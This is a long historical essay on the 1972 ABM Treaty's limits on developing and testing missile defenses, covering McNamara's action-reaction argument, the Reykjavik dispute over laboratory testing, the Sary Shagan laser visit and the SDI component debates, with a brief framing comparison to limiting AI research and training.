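# The ABM Treaty's limits on developing and testing missile defenses, and what they suggest for AI

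## Why the treaty limited missile defenses before they were deployed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972, and it remained in force until the United States withdrew in June 2002. Its main rule allowed each side two small defensive sites (one, after a 1974 amendment) and banned defenses that would cover a country's whole territory. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Governments that wanted to limit artificial intelligence during research or training would similarly have to restrict something that does not fully exist yet.

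### How a missile defense of 1970 worked

A strategic ballistic missile is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The warhead coasts through space and comes down at about 17,000 miles an hour, so a defense has only minutes to stop it.

Safeguard, the American system of the period, used a very large radar to detect incoming warheads at long range and calculate their paths. Another radar, closer to the launchers, tracked the warheads as they approached and guided the interceptors, which were missiles fired from underground. The Spartan interceptor flew out to meet the warheads far away, and the shorter-range Sprint intercepted any that got through, inside the atmosphere. Both carried nuclear warheads. An explosion some tens of kilometers from its target could disable it with neutrons, so the designers did not have to achieve a direct hit, which would have been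 much harder. The main radars were phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish and can therefore follow many objects at once.

Missile defenses could fail in several ways. Time's *Defense: The Atomic Arsenal* explained that a defense using an earlier interceptor would have to tell real warheads from decoys, and that its own nuclear explosions could black out its tracking equipment. The radars were also few, large and easy to hit.

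### Why a defense could bring more warheads

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the best-known case against such systems in *Mutual Deterrence*, the speech in which he also announced an American one. McNamara (1967) said American security depended on "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society. He said US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its people and half of its industry. By those figures, a Soviet defense would have had to stop more than four in five of the weapons to keep the damage below that level.

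The attacker can also overwhelm a defense by adding weapons. Suppose a defense has 100 interceptors and each stops one warhead. An attacker with 100 single-warhead missiles gets nothing through, but if the attacker puts three warheads on each missile, 200 of the 300 get through. The defender can buy more interceptors and the attacker can respond with more warheads, but the defender has to stop every warhead aimed at a city to protect it.

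McNamara also wanted planners to assume the worst plausible case, which meant treating the other side's defense as effective long before anyone knew whether it was. He called the result the "action-reaction phenomenon". In *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967), he predicted that if the United States built a heavy defense, the Soviet Union would enlarge its offensive forces until they canceled the advantage.

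McNamara's main example was Moscow. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he reported that the Soviet Union had started to deploy a missile defense around the city, along with another type of system elsewhere that might have some ability against missiles. The Pentagon had been preparing a response. Its force plan for the 1967 to 1971 budgets, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, included Minuteman missiles with several warheads each and work on "penetration aids", meaning decoys and other devices for getting past a defense. Under the plan, these aids would be available, if needed, within the warning time that intelligence gave of Soviet ABM *development*, so American planners did not intend to wait for deployment before they reacted.

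The multiple warheads, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), let one missile hit several targets. The United States began testing them in August 1968, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union scaled back its plans for the Moscow defense. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a CIA report on those plans from August 1970. The analysts thought Soviet planners had probably recognized that an attacker could beat the system, either by sending too many warheads at once or by sending them until the interceptors ran out. The Moscow defense was modest, and its own builders seem to have come to doubt it, but it helped cause a lasting increase in the number of warheads.

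It is harder to say how much this helped. Bureaucratic and domestic pressures also pushed both arsenals up, and the United States continued its MIRV program after the original reason for it had mostly gone. One senator complained in a 1972 speech in the Congressional Record that MIRV was meant to get through a large defense, and that the case for continuing it had largely disappeared now that the treaty held defenses to low levels. Action and reaction seem to explain the start of the MIRV program better than its continuation.

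Critics of missile defense also worried about its effect in a crisis. A defense that could never stop a full attack might still handle the weakened retaliation of a country that had just lost many of its missiles. Each government might then see some advantage in firing first, and suspect that the other did too.

### The case for building defenses

Many people in Nixon's administration disagreed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics and computing to eventually produce a far better missile defense than the Soviet Union could build, so limiting defenses would bargain away an American lead. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, argued in a May 1969 memorandum, reproduced by Burr, that a ban on defenses would make Soviet retaliation more destructive. He thought the prospect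 of greater damage would probably weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. On this view, a defense strengthens deterrence because it makes American threats easier to believe.

The two senators who voted against the treaty, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, called it immoral because the United States would give up an available means of defending its own people (Lang 2017, *SMDC History*).

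That objection depends on whether the defense would have saved them. It might have against a few Chinese missiles, or one fired by accident, and the system McNamara announced in 1967 was a thin one, officially meant to defend against China. Against the Soviet Union, it depended on Soviet leaders leaving their forces as they were, and the American response to the Moscow system gives little reason to expect that. Defending missile silos looked more promising, since a silo defense can let some warheads through and still be useful. But Kissinger's staff estimated in January 1971 that, against the worst threat projected for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defense.

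Congress strongly influenced the decision to limit missile defenses. In August 1969 the first phase of Safeguard survived in the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get their full system of twelve sites soon, and, as Maurer shows, they began to favor a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to whatever level Congress would fund. They wavered when Congress later seemed more willing to fund missile defense, but the treaty's eventual backers included some who thought missile defense dangerous and others who thought it premature. In June 1972 Kissinger defended the treaty to Congress with an argument close to McNamara's, that limits on defense reduced the incentive to keep adding offensive weapons.

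### What the treaty allowed

Under the basic prohibition in Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), neither country may deploy a defense of its whole territory or "provide a base for such a defense". In its letter submitting the treaty to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) gave radars as the example of a base, including radars built for another purpose if they could support a nationwide system.

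Article III then made two exceptions. Each country could defend its capital and one field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. Each defended area had a radius of 150 kilometers, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not merge into a regional defense. Two hundred interceptors could not stop thousands of warheads, so they did not threaten either country's ability to retaliate. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep its Moscow system. The United States could finish its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but had to abandon another it had begun in Montana.

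Neither government much wanted its second site. On July 3, 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a Protocol that cut each country's allowance from two sites to one and let each switch once to its other location. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States activated Grand Forks in October 1975 and closed it within months because it cost too much for the little protection it gave.

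The treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other's territory. Each relied on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for reconnaissance satellites and other remote intelligence systems. Article XII barred each country from interfering with the other's systems or deliberately hiding its own activities from them. The Arms Control Association notes that no earlier treaty had forbidden such interference.

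The US and Soviet governments could not always tell from satellite photographs whether the other was complying, so Article XIII required them to set up a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which they did in December 1972. Either government could raise suspicious activity there, and the other could offer an explanation. The SCC also considered amendments and how changing circumstances affected the treaty, but it could not compel either government to hand over information. The two governments also had to review the treaty together every five years.

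Those reviews mattered because the treaty had no end date, though either party could withdraw on six months' notice. The Senate approved it 88 to 2 on August 3, 1972, and it entered into force on October 3.

### Why a ban on deployment was not enough

A limit on deployed sites protects a country only if the country would notice a violation in time to respond. The danger is "breakout," in which a government prepares quietly, then leaves or breaks the treaty and deploys the forbidden defense before its rival can react.

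With the technology of 1972, interceptors were of little use without large radars. These radars took years to build, and satellites could watch the construction. A country that saw many of them going up would know years ahead that a nationwide defense was coming. This is why the treaty prohibited a "base" for such a defense.

Mobile systems would have removed most of that delay. Launchers and radars on vehicles need little site preparation. A country could build them in factories, store them indoors, and drive them into position, where satellites would have trouble counting them. Weapons in orbit would not stay over one permitted site and could defend a whole country. Once a government had tested such a system and knew it worked, it would only have to produce and deploy it, which it might do quickly. If the treaty had banned only deployment, the other side might have learned of a violation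 too late to respond.

So Article V forbids each party to "develop, test, or deploy" sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems and their components. The Department of State listed this ban among the detailed provisions that would make the basic deployment limits effective. The narrative that the US government published with the treaty's text, and updated into the 1990s, gives a purpose broader than warning time: to reduce the "pressures of technological change and its unsettling impact on the strategic balance". American budget plans of the 1960s suggest that developing a defense is enough to make the other side start designing countermeasures. If so, a ban that begins at deployment would allow much of the arms race to continue.

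American officials argued over this position before the government adopted it. In August 1971 Ronald Spiers, who ran the State Department's bureau for political-military affairs, warned that limiting one type of defense would intensify the arms race if other types remained unrestricted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed restrictions on future systems, while Packard supported them. Kissinger wanted to postpone the question, since such systems would not be an operational problem until the 1980s. Waiting had some merit, because nobody could describe the weapons in any detail. But by the 1980s each country might have had working prototypes to protect, which would have made a ban harder to accept.

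Nixon decided within days. According to Burr, he told his negotiators to seek a ban on developing, testing, producing and deploying space-based, air-based, sea-based and mobile land-based systems. Production was later dropped from the ban, and Article V does not mention it. Nixon left room for work on fixed land-based lasers, which interested his administration. The treaty also allowed the testing of fixed land-based defenses at agreed ranges and left the deployment of new kinds of technology to a separate agreed statement.

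The treaty therefore treated a weapon differently according to where it stood and how far along it was. Research here means study and laboratory work, and development, as the American side understood the word, began when a prototype was ready for the field. For defenses built from the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972, the rules after the 1974 Protocol came to this:

| Stage | Fixed, land-based | Sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based |
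|---|---|---|
| Research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Development and testing | Field tests at agreed ranges, with at most 15 test launchers | Banned |
| Deployment | One site with 100 launchers and 100 interceptors | Banned |

The treaty left research unrestricted in both columns largely because neither country could see inside the other's laboratories. It allowed tests of fixed systems for a different reason. Maurer reports that some American officials wanted a complete ban on missile defenses, partly because it would have been easier to police, since any test that a satellite detected would have been a violation. Laird and Packard wanted the United States to be able to keep testing so that it could deploy a defense later if politics allowed. To keep that ability, they accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating, and each country then had to judge from a distance whether a test it observed was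 permitted.

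## Where permitted research ended and banned development began

To decide whether a missile-defense test photographed by satellite in the 1970s broke the ABM Treaty, an analyst in Washington or Moscow had to know where the launcher stood and whether it could move. The design of the launcher and interceptor could also matter. The treaty did not restrict the laboratory work engineers did before they brought the equipment to the range.

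### The rules for field tests

Article IV exempts defenses "used for development or testing" at agreed test ranges from the limits on deployment, but it allows each side only 15 test launchers. Without that cap, a government could have built a working defense and called it a test site.

The US delegation listed the existing ABM test ranges on April 26, 1972: White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and a Soviet range near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet reply of May 5 appears in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the record that accompanied the treaty. The Soviet delegation confirmed a common understanding of what the ranges were but did not name its own, and said that national means were enough to identify them. The US delegation had also said that neither country would put ABM components at any other range without prior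 agreement. The Soviet delegation replied only that the treaty's wording on this was "sufficiently clear".

The delegations had to agree on what "mobile" meant in Article V(1), which banned mobile defenses. In May 1971 the Americans said the ban should cover any launcher or radar that was not of a "permanent fixed" type. That would include equipment on wheels and equipment that a crew could take apart and move. The Americans asked for the Soviet view then and again in January 1972, and in April the Soviets replied that there was "a general common understanding on this matter".

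Some restrictions applied even to fixed defenses on land. Article V(2) banned the development, testing and deployment of launchers that fire more than one interceptor at a time, and of automatic systems for reloading launchers quickly. Agreed Statement E extended the ban to interceptors that carry more than one independently guided warhead. These designs would have greatly weakened the limit of 100 launchers. With three guided warheads on each interceptor, for example, a site could have attacked 300 incoming warheads while satellite images still showed 100 launchers.

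For defenses built from interceptors, launchers and radars, the provisions combine as follows:

| Type of defense | Laboratory work | Field testing | Deployment after 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, land-based, with ordinary launchers and interceptors | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges, with at most 15 launchers | One site with 100 launchers |
| Fixed, land-based, with multiple-shot or rapid-reload launchers, or several guided warheads per interceptor | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
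| Sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

Americans later argued over whether Article V covered space-based lasers and other new technologies, but they agreed on much else. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, found that both sides agreed the treaty allowed research into new technologies and the development and testing of fixed land-based systems at the agreed ranges.

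### What "develop" meant

The treaty does not define "develop". In ordinary use, the word could cover years of design work before any testing, and a ban that included that work would have been very hard to enforce.

Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a narrower definition in 1972. He said the prohibition would start where "field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model". A prototype is an early version of the intended weapon. A breadboard model is a rougher assembly, built to test whether the parts work together.

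Smith's answer appears in the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). The paper defends the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program of research into missile defenses, many of them based in space. President Ronald Reagan began the program after a speech in March 1983. Heritage preferred a looser reading of the treaty, under which development could continue up to deployment, so it had no obvious reason to overstate what Smith had said.

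Under Smith's definition, engineers could design a space-based interceptor, build it and run it in a laboratory without breaking the treaty, but they could not test it in the field. Heritage concluded that development under the treaty began when testing did. On that reading, the ban on development added little to the ban on testing.

This definition was American. The agreed statements and common understandings of 1972 contain no Soviet equivalent, and the Soviet replies on testing recorded there concern test ranges and mobile equipment. Soviet negotiators seem to have accepted the American idea of where development began, though nobody asked them to sign a definition.

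The Arms Control Association explains that the line between permitted research and banned development fell where each country could begin to check on the other. Satellites and other sensors have some chance of detecting a field test of an interceptor, which usually involves a launch, a target and working radars, but they may detect nothing from a test inside a building.

The treaty's ban on deliberate concealment did not solve this problem, because under Article XII it did not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A factory that had always assembled missiles under a roof could continue to do so.

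A country could therefore get fairly close to a forbidden weapon before it did anything illegal. But relying on an interceptor that had never flown would be an enormous risk. The field test was often both the step that made a hidden program militarily useful and the step that an adversary could see. This argument is weaker for lasers, because engineers can learn a good deal by firing one indoors.

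### What Gorbachev wanted to add

After SDI began, the Soviet government wanted to ban research as well as development. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko admitted in January 1985 that a ban on research would be hard to verify, especially where the research consisted of people writing papers. Two months later, at arms talks in Geneva, Soviet negotiators nevertheless proposed banning the development of space weapons "including scientific research".

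The CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986) describes how Soviet officials tried to explain which research they wanted to ban. In informal conversations, they distinguished exploratory research from "purposeful" research, which the military paid for to create a particular weapon. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, told Time in August 1985 that he had no objection to fundamental science. He wanted to stop projects that had reached models, prototypes or field tests. He said satellites could verify this, since they could already make out license plates.

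By June 1986 the Soviet negotiators had dropped the reference to scientific research. They proposed that "develop", for space-based defenses, should mean building or testing a mockup or test model, whether inside or outside a laboratory. Satellites could not verify compliance inside laboratories, so the Soviets offered to open laboratories to inspection. In late 1985 the United States had suggested that the two sides visit each other's laboratories to clear up misunderstandings about research that would remain legal, but Gorbachev would accept inspections only to verify a ban.

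The proposed line would have stopped American programs at an earlier stage than Soviet ones. A Soviet weapons bureau normally built its first mockup after the government had approved full-scale development, while American contractors often built mockups before the Pentagon had chosen a design. The CIA also pointed out that the proposals did not restrict fixed land-based work, including the lasers at Sary Shagan, an area where it thought the Soviet Union was relatively strong. That suited Moscow, though the treaty had treated fixed and space-based defenses differently since 1972.

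Gorbachev brought a version of the idea to his meeting with Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12, 1986. The State Department's *Additional Guidance for Defense and Space Negotiating Group* (1986) contains the texts the two sides exchanged. Under the last Soviet draft, both countries would give up, for ten years, their right to leave the treaty and would eliminate their strategic offensive arms in that time. The draft banned testing space-based parts of a missile defense in space, "except research and testing conducted in laboratories".

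Reagan's last draft contained the same ten-year promise. It allowed "research, development and testing, which are permitted by the ABM Treaty" and did not mention laboratories. It also let either country deploy defenses after the ten years. The drafts differed on which offensive weapons to eliminate, but Gorbachev thought the two sides could settle that when they wrote the agreement.

If both governments had accepted Smith's definition, the word "laboratory" would have changed the rules less than one might expect from the argument over it. Article V already prohibited field tests of a space-based prototype. The Soviet text would also have banned tests in space of devices too limited to count as components of a defense.

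The larger effect of the reference to laboratories would have been to rule out the broad reading of the treaty. Under that reading, which the Reagan administration had announced a year earlier, the bans on development and testing did not cover new technologies such as lasers. The administration had said it would keep SDI within the stricter reading for the time being. Gorbachev told Reagan that without the reference, one country could do such work anywhere and still claim to comply.

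He also objected that the United States could spend ten years testing defenses in space while both countries destroyed their missiles, and would then be ready to deploy the defenses. He said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he went home with that agreement.

Reagan's replies appear in the Soviet record of the last session, *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986). The English version is translated from Russian, so his exact words are uncertain. One of several reasons he gave for refusing was that he did not think even a strict reading of the treaty confined tests of ABM components to laboratories. He was right about fixed land-based components, which could be tested at the test ranges, but his view was hard to reconcile with what Smith had told the Senate about space-based ones.

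He also said that researchers sometimes have to leave the laboratory to find out whether something works. He wanted a defense available in case someone built nuclear missiles again after the two countries had destroyed theirs, and he compared it to keeping a gas mask.

Much of Reagan's argument was about American politics. He said he had promised the public that he would not give up SDI, and that his critics would treat the word "laboratory" as a surrender. His chief of staff, Donald Regan, gave reporters much the same account of the refusal, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

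Near the end of the meeting, Gorbachev said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space. He had earlier insisted on keeping such weapons out of the atmosphere as well. Read literally, the new demand was smaller, since it would have allowed outdoor tests on the ground. Reagan did not ask what had changed, and the meeting ended a few exchanges later.

The two leaders had ended their meeting over the word "laboratory" without settling what it meant, and Soviet officials soon began to suggest that it was negotiable. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* (1986) collected their remarks. Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, said Moscow could accept the restrictive American reading of the treaty if Washington would abide by it. Roald Sagdeyev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, reportedly argued that some tests could take place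 in orbit, because scientists regarded manned space stations as laboratories. He also reportedly suggested a limit on laser power.

The restriction probably would not have slowed SDI much at first. Heritage had argued in 1985 that none of the program's mobile systems had come near the development stage, and Gorbachev said in June 1986 that the United States had roughly reached the level of laboratory research. Jack Matlock, who worked on Soviet affairs for Reagan, was among those who later thought the president had been wrong to believe that the limits would harm the program. The limits might have mattered more over ten years, because a government deciding in 1996 whether to deploy a space-based defense would have had no results from tests in space.

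### What visitors found at Sary Shagan

A limit on laboratory work would also have required each government to know what the other was doing indoors. The dispute over a laser at Sary Shagan suggests that they could have been badly wrong about this.

The Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* credited the laser facility with "some capability to attack U.S. satellites", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. In *Reference note*, Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who directed Soviet work of this kind, complained to his government in February 1987 that American officials went further and expected the complex to be able to destroy warheads by 1990. He added that the British foreign secretary had cited the complex as a reason for supporting British participation in SDI. The Soviet government publicly maintained that the site only tracked satellites, with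 thousands of times less power than a weapon would need.

Under the treaty, the Soviet Union could have developed a much stronger laser there, because the facility was fixed, on land and at an agreed test range. The accusation mattered because it helped Washington argue that the Soviet Union was already building its own version of SDI.

Velikhov wanted to invite American scientists and journalists to look inside. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was torn. He worried that even if the present equipment was harmless, the Pentagon would cite the size of the buildings and the purpose of the range as evidence of what the Soviet Union intended to build later.

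A more hostile Soviet assessment of the proposal, *Reference Note on the Proposal of Comrade Y. P. Velikhov*, described one installation as a mock-up of a guidance system for laser weapons, with a laser of about 5 kilowatts. A specialist would see at once that it was not a measuring device. The Soviet government had been telling the truth about the laser's low power but misleading people about its purpose. The note also predicted that visitors would conclude either that Soviet technology was backward or that the modern equipment was somewhere else. It asked why the Soviet Union should prove that it had no laser capable of undermining SDI. At least some Soviet officials, then, saw an advantage in letting the Americans overestimate Soviet laser technology.

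The visit finally took place in July 1989. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged it with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (1989), three of the visitors, Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, published fact sheets based on what they saw and what the resident scientists told them.

The strongest laser produced 20 kilowatts, and only 1 or 2 kilowatts reached the device that pointed the beam at the sky. A separate system combined the light of 19 ruby lasers of 5 watts each. The mirrors were uncooled and exposed to the air in the building. The computer equipment used 1960s technology and punch cards. The staff had used the lasers to track aircraft fitted with special reflectors up to 60 or 70 kilometers away. They had also tried to track a satellite but never managed to do so continuously.

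An outside observer would have had trouble working this out, because the complex's 5-megawatt power supply seems large for a 20-kilowatt laser. The laser turned only about 5 percent of the energy it consumed into light, so running it took around 400 kilowatts. The supply also served the other lasers, the computers, the lighting and the cooling.

The 5-megawatt figure would have set a rough upper limit on what the site could do. A laser of the same efficiency using all of that power would have produced a beam of about 250 kilowatts, some 12 times the actual output. The visitors estimated that damaging a satellite would take a laser 1,000 times more powerful than the one they saw.

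Even that limit holds only if a weapon draws its energy steadily from the ordinary supply. Near the laser buildings, the group saw an unfinished underground room about 70 meters long, with blast doors and a heavy blast wall above it. Their hosts said that workers had built it around 1970 for a high-powered laser, and that one idea had been to power the laser with chemical explosions. An observer would have learned very little about such a device by measuring the site's electricity use. The designers had abandoned the project at an early stage, but the room remained nearly twenty years later. An analyst who saw it in 1989 could have correctly inferred that the Soviet Union had once wanted a laser weapon, but would have been wrong to conclude that it still did.

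In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989), a Pentagon spokesman said the visitors' videotape confirmed what the department had been saying for four years, and that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite. The article gives no Pentagon measurements to compare with the visitors' figures. It reports that the department was asking for $94.5 million that year for similar American weapons and using the Soviet capability as a justification. This makes it hard to know how much of the original estimate was an honest mistake.

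Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, raised the better objection that the group had taken a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger military effort. The Soviet assessment from 1987 partly supports him, since it mentions an air-defense laser at the same test range and a newer project, called Gamma, that was due to place an experimental module there by 1991. The visitors had good evidence about the machines they saw, but they could not rule out a stronger laser in a building they did not enter.

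The two governments kept trying visits anyway. In December 1989, ten Soviet scientists and arms negotiators toured the contractor TRW's laser test site in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (1989), American officials hoped the tour would help their proposal to make laboratory visits a regular part of a treaty on space defenses.

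## What counted as a component: test cases from the Strategic Defense Initiative

Article V banned field tests of "ABM systems or components" in the air or in space, so the Pentagon could still fly a telescope or put a laser in orbit for a missile-defense experiment if the device was neither a system nor a component. American officials and their critics spent much of the 1980s arguing about which devices were components.

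The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) raised many questions about what counted as a component. The Pentagon expected to spend about $26 billion over five years on sensors, lasers, particle beams, high-speed projectiles and the computers that would coordinate them. Officials described the program as research that would let a future president and Congress decide, in the early 1990s, whether to develop a defense.

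### Components, adjuncts and subcomponents

Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, and lists the components such systems had in 1972: interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On the narrow reading, a later device is also a component if it is "capable of substituting for" one of these. A laser that can destroy a missile can substitute for an interceptor, and an infrared telescope that can find warheads and guide interceptors to them can substitute for a radar.

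Matthew Bunn, a supporter of the treaty, explains in *The ABM Treaty and National Security* (1990) that the negotiators agreed to leave "adjuncts" unrestricted, meaning devices that help a component but cannot replace it. SDI planners hoped, for example, to fire a beam of neutral particles at objects in space and measure the radiation that came off them, since a heavy warhead would give off more than a light decoy. This would help a radar a great deal, but the beam could not search the sky or guide an interceptor, so Bunn thought it could count as an adjunct. A much brighter beam might destroy the warhead, in which case it would substitute for an interceptor.

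The Pentagon also relied on the idea of a "subcomponent", a part of a component, such as the mirror of a laser weapon. The treaty does not mention subcomponents, and the Pentagon concluded that the treaty did not limit them.

| Device | What it can do | Field test in the air or in space |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Serve as an interceptor, launcher or radar, or replace one | Banned |
| Adjunct | Help a component without being able to replace it | Allowed |
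| Subcomponent | Serve as one part of a component | Allowed |

These definitions do not specify how well a device has to perform before it can "substitute" for a component. A laser might be able to destroy one missile, as an interceptor does, but be far too slow to stop an attack by hundreds.

### How the Pentagon classified its tests

The Pentagon explained its approach in an appendix to its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). Its reviewers had examined fifteen major experiments. Five involved testing fixed, land-based components at agreed ranges, which the treaty allowed at full capability. One of these was a test of a radar that the Pentagon planned to install permanently in an existing building. The reviewers noted that the radar would need the building for support, which helped show that it was not mobile.

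The other ten experiments would either stay in the laboratory or use devices that were not components. For lasers and other new technologies, the reviewers considered whether the device could replace a traditional component, whether it would be tested like one, and how the engineers intended to use it in the experiment.

That last question fits awkwardly with another of the Pentagon's principles, which was to judge capabilities, not intentions. The principle was convenient for SDI, because the program's declared purpose was missile defense, and almost every device in it would have been suspect if purpose had counted. But there was also a good reason for the principle, since satellites could give each government some idea of what the other's equipment could do but very little idea of what its engineers intended.

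Half of the ten experiments were "not fully defined" when the Pentagon told Congress that they would comply with the treaty. In practice, it was promising to design the equipment around it. For example, the Pentagon planned a satellite experiment to detect rising missiles by their hot exhaust plumes. To keep the satellite from replacing a radar, engineers might have it measure the plumes but not in real time. They could study the data afterward, but nobody could use the satellite to direct a defense during an attack.

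A senior Pentagon official had to clear any project that raised a reasonable question about compliance before it could enter testing or prototype construction. Bunn objected that the Pentagon was regulating itself, in secret, and did not consult the Soviet Union about the definitions it used.

### Two satellites and a Delta rocket

In September 1986 a Delta rocket carried two satellites into orbit, and one of them attacked the other. The target fired its engine during the attack to imitate a Soviet missile that was still accelerating.

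The Pentagon's 1985 rules allowed a space-based interceptor to attack an object in orbit that stood in for an antisatellite weapon, but not to attack a strategic missile. The interceptor in SDI's 1986 Delta 180 test was also poorly suited to missile defense. Its top speed was 3 kilometers per second, while planners wanted 5 to 10 from a working weapon. It found its target only because the target broadcast its position and carried a large radar reflector, which made it thousands of times easier to detect.

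The target caused more legal difficulty than the interceptor. The treaty's restrictions also covered devices tested "in an ABM mode", which included trying to intercept a target that moved like a strategic missile during the part of the flight under test. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, likened the target to the upper stage of a Soviet missile under thrust. According to Bunn, the Soviet Union reportedly complained at the next session of the SCC.

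Abrahamson's description points to a problem SDI's managers had throughout the program. They wanted tests impressive enough to keep political support, but a space test was legal only if the equipment could not do the job of a real missile defense component.

Delta 181, which flew on February 8, 1988, was a more cautious test. The rocket released 14 objects, including mock warheads, decoys and four small rockets that fired while sensors on the rocket's second stage observed them. The sensors also tracked a research rocket launched from Hawaii, but the test did not include an attempted interception.

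Some officials had wanted to go further. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, one speaker said that Delta 180 had shown a sensor could pick out the metal of a missile inside its exhaust plume, and that Delta 181 should test whether an interceptor could hit the missile. The narrow reading of the treaty ruled out such a test. In *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) similarly complained that the sensors should have tracked real ballistic missiles so that an interceptor could attack them.

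Bunn used the same flight to argue that the treaty left SDI enough room. Designers of future sensors needed to know how warheads, decoys and plumes looked in space, and Delta 181 collected a lot of that information without raising any serious legal question. He was right about the sensors, but the flight could not show whether a sensor and an interceptor would work together. Holmes and Weinrod had a point there, though testing the two together would also have brought the United States much closer to a weapon.

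### The telescope on a Boeing 767

The Airborne Optical Adjunct was a modified Boeing 767 with a three-ton infrared telescope for tracking warheads in space. Its name was part of the legal argument, because the treaty allowed an adjunct on an aircraft but banned an airborne device that could substitute for a radar.

SDI officials first said the aircraft would find targets at long range, track them, tell warheads from decoys and pass the information to a ground-based radar. Bunn pointed out that Safeguard's long-range radar had done essentially the same job. After people questioned the project's legality, the officials described it more modestly. In 1988 they told Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, that the aircraft could not find an uncooperative target and perform "closed-loop" tracking, in which a sensor uses its own measurements to keep following an object. A year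 later they announced an upgrade that would add closed-loop tracking.

They also argued that the telescope saw too little of the sky at once to search for missiles as a radar would. This was a limitation, but the telescope moved on rails inside the aircraft and could look through its window from different angles, so it could cover a larger area over time.

The Pentagon planned to fly the aircraft at the Kwajalein test range, where it could observe warheads and decoys from missile tests. Under the narrow reading, the aircraft was not allowed to help guide an interceptor to them. John Rhinelander, a former legal adviser to the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought in 1987 that the aircraft came closer to being a component than any other SDI device.

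The Soviet Union would have had great difficulty checking the Pentagon's claims about this aircraft. Soviet satellites could photograph the 767, but the pictures would not show whether its computers were capable of closed-loop tracking. The plume-detecting satellite raised the same problem. Under Rhinelander's legal standard, a satellite was a component if it supplied enough information to launch an interceptor without other ABM tracking sensors. SDI officials said their first satellite could not do this, mainly because of its limited computers and communications equipment.

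Another program, Queen Match, launched infrared sensors on rockets from Shemya Island, Alaska, to observe Soviet missile tests. Shemya was not an agreed ABM test range, so the launches were legal only if the sensors could not replace a radar. The Pentagon said they could not replace one but did not publicly explain why. Based on photographs, Bunn thought the sensors might be too small to do so. In August 1988 the Soviet Union raised the matter at a review of the treaty and asked to inspect the site.

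### A laser bright enough to destroy a missile

Zenith Star was the most ambitious of the planned tests. SDI intended to put Alpha, a laser with a potential power of at least two megawatts, into orbit with a four-meter mirror and fire it at rockets. The test would cost about $2 billion and take place in the late 1990s. Engineers were still testing the laser and the mirror on the ground when Bunn wrote about them in 1990.

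The power of a laser matters less than its brightness, which also depends on how narrow a beam it can produce. Engineers measure brightness in watts per steradian, a steradian being a unit for the width of a cone. Dividing the brightness, B, by the square of the distance, R, gives the intensity of the light on the target:

I = B / R²

Bunn estimated Zenith Star's brightness at about 10¹⁸ watts per steradian. At 500 kilometers, the formula gives about 4 million watts per square meter, or 400 watts per square centimeter. At 1,000 kilometers, the intensity is a quarter of that, so the laser would have to stay on the same spot four times as long to deliver the same energy. Bunn concluded that Zenith Star could destroy the missiles of the time, which had no special protection against lasers, from hundreds of kilometers away.

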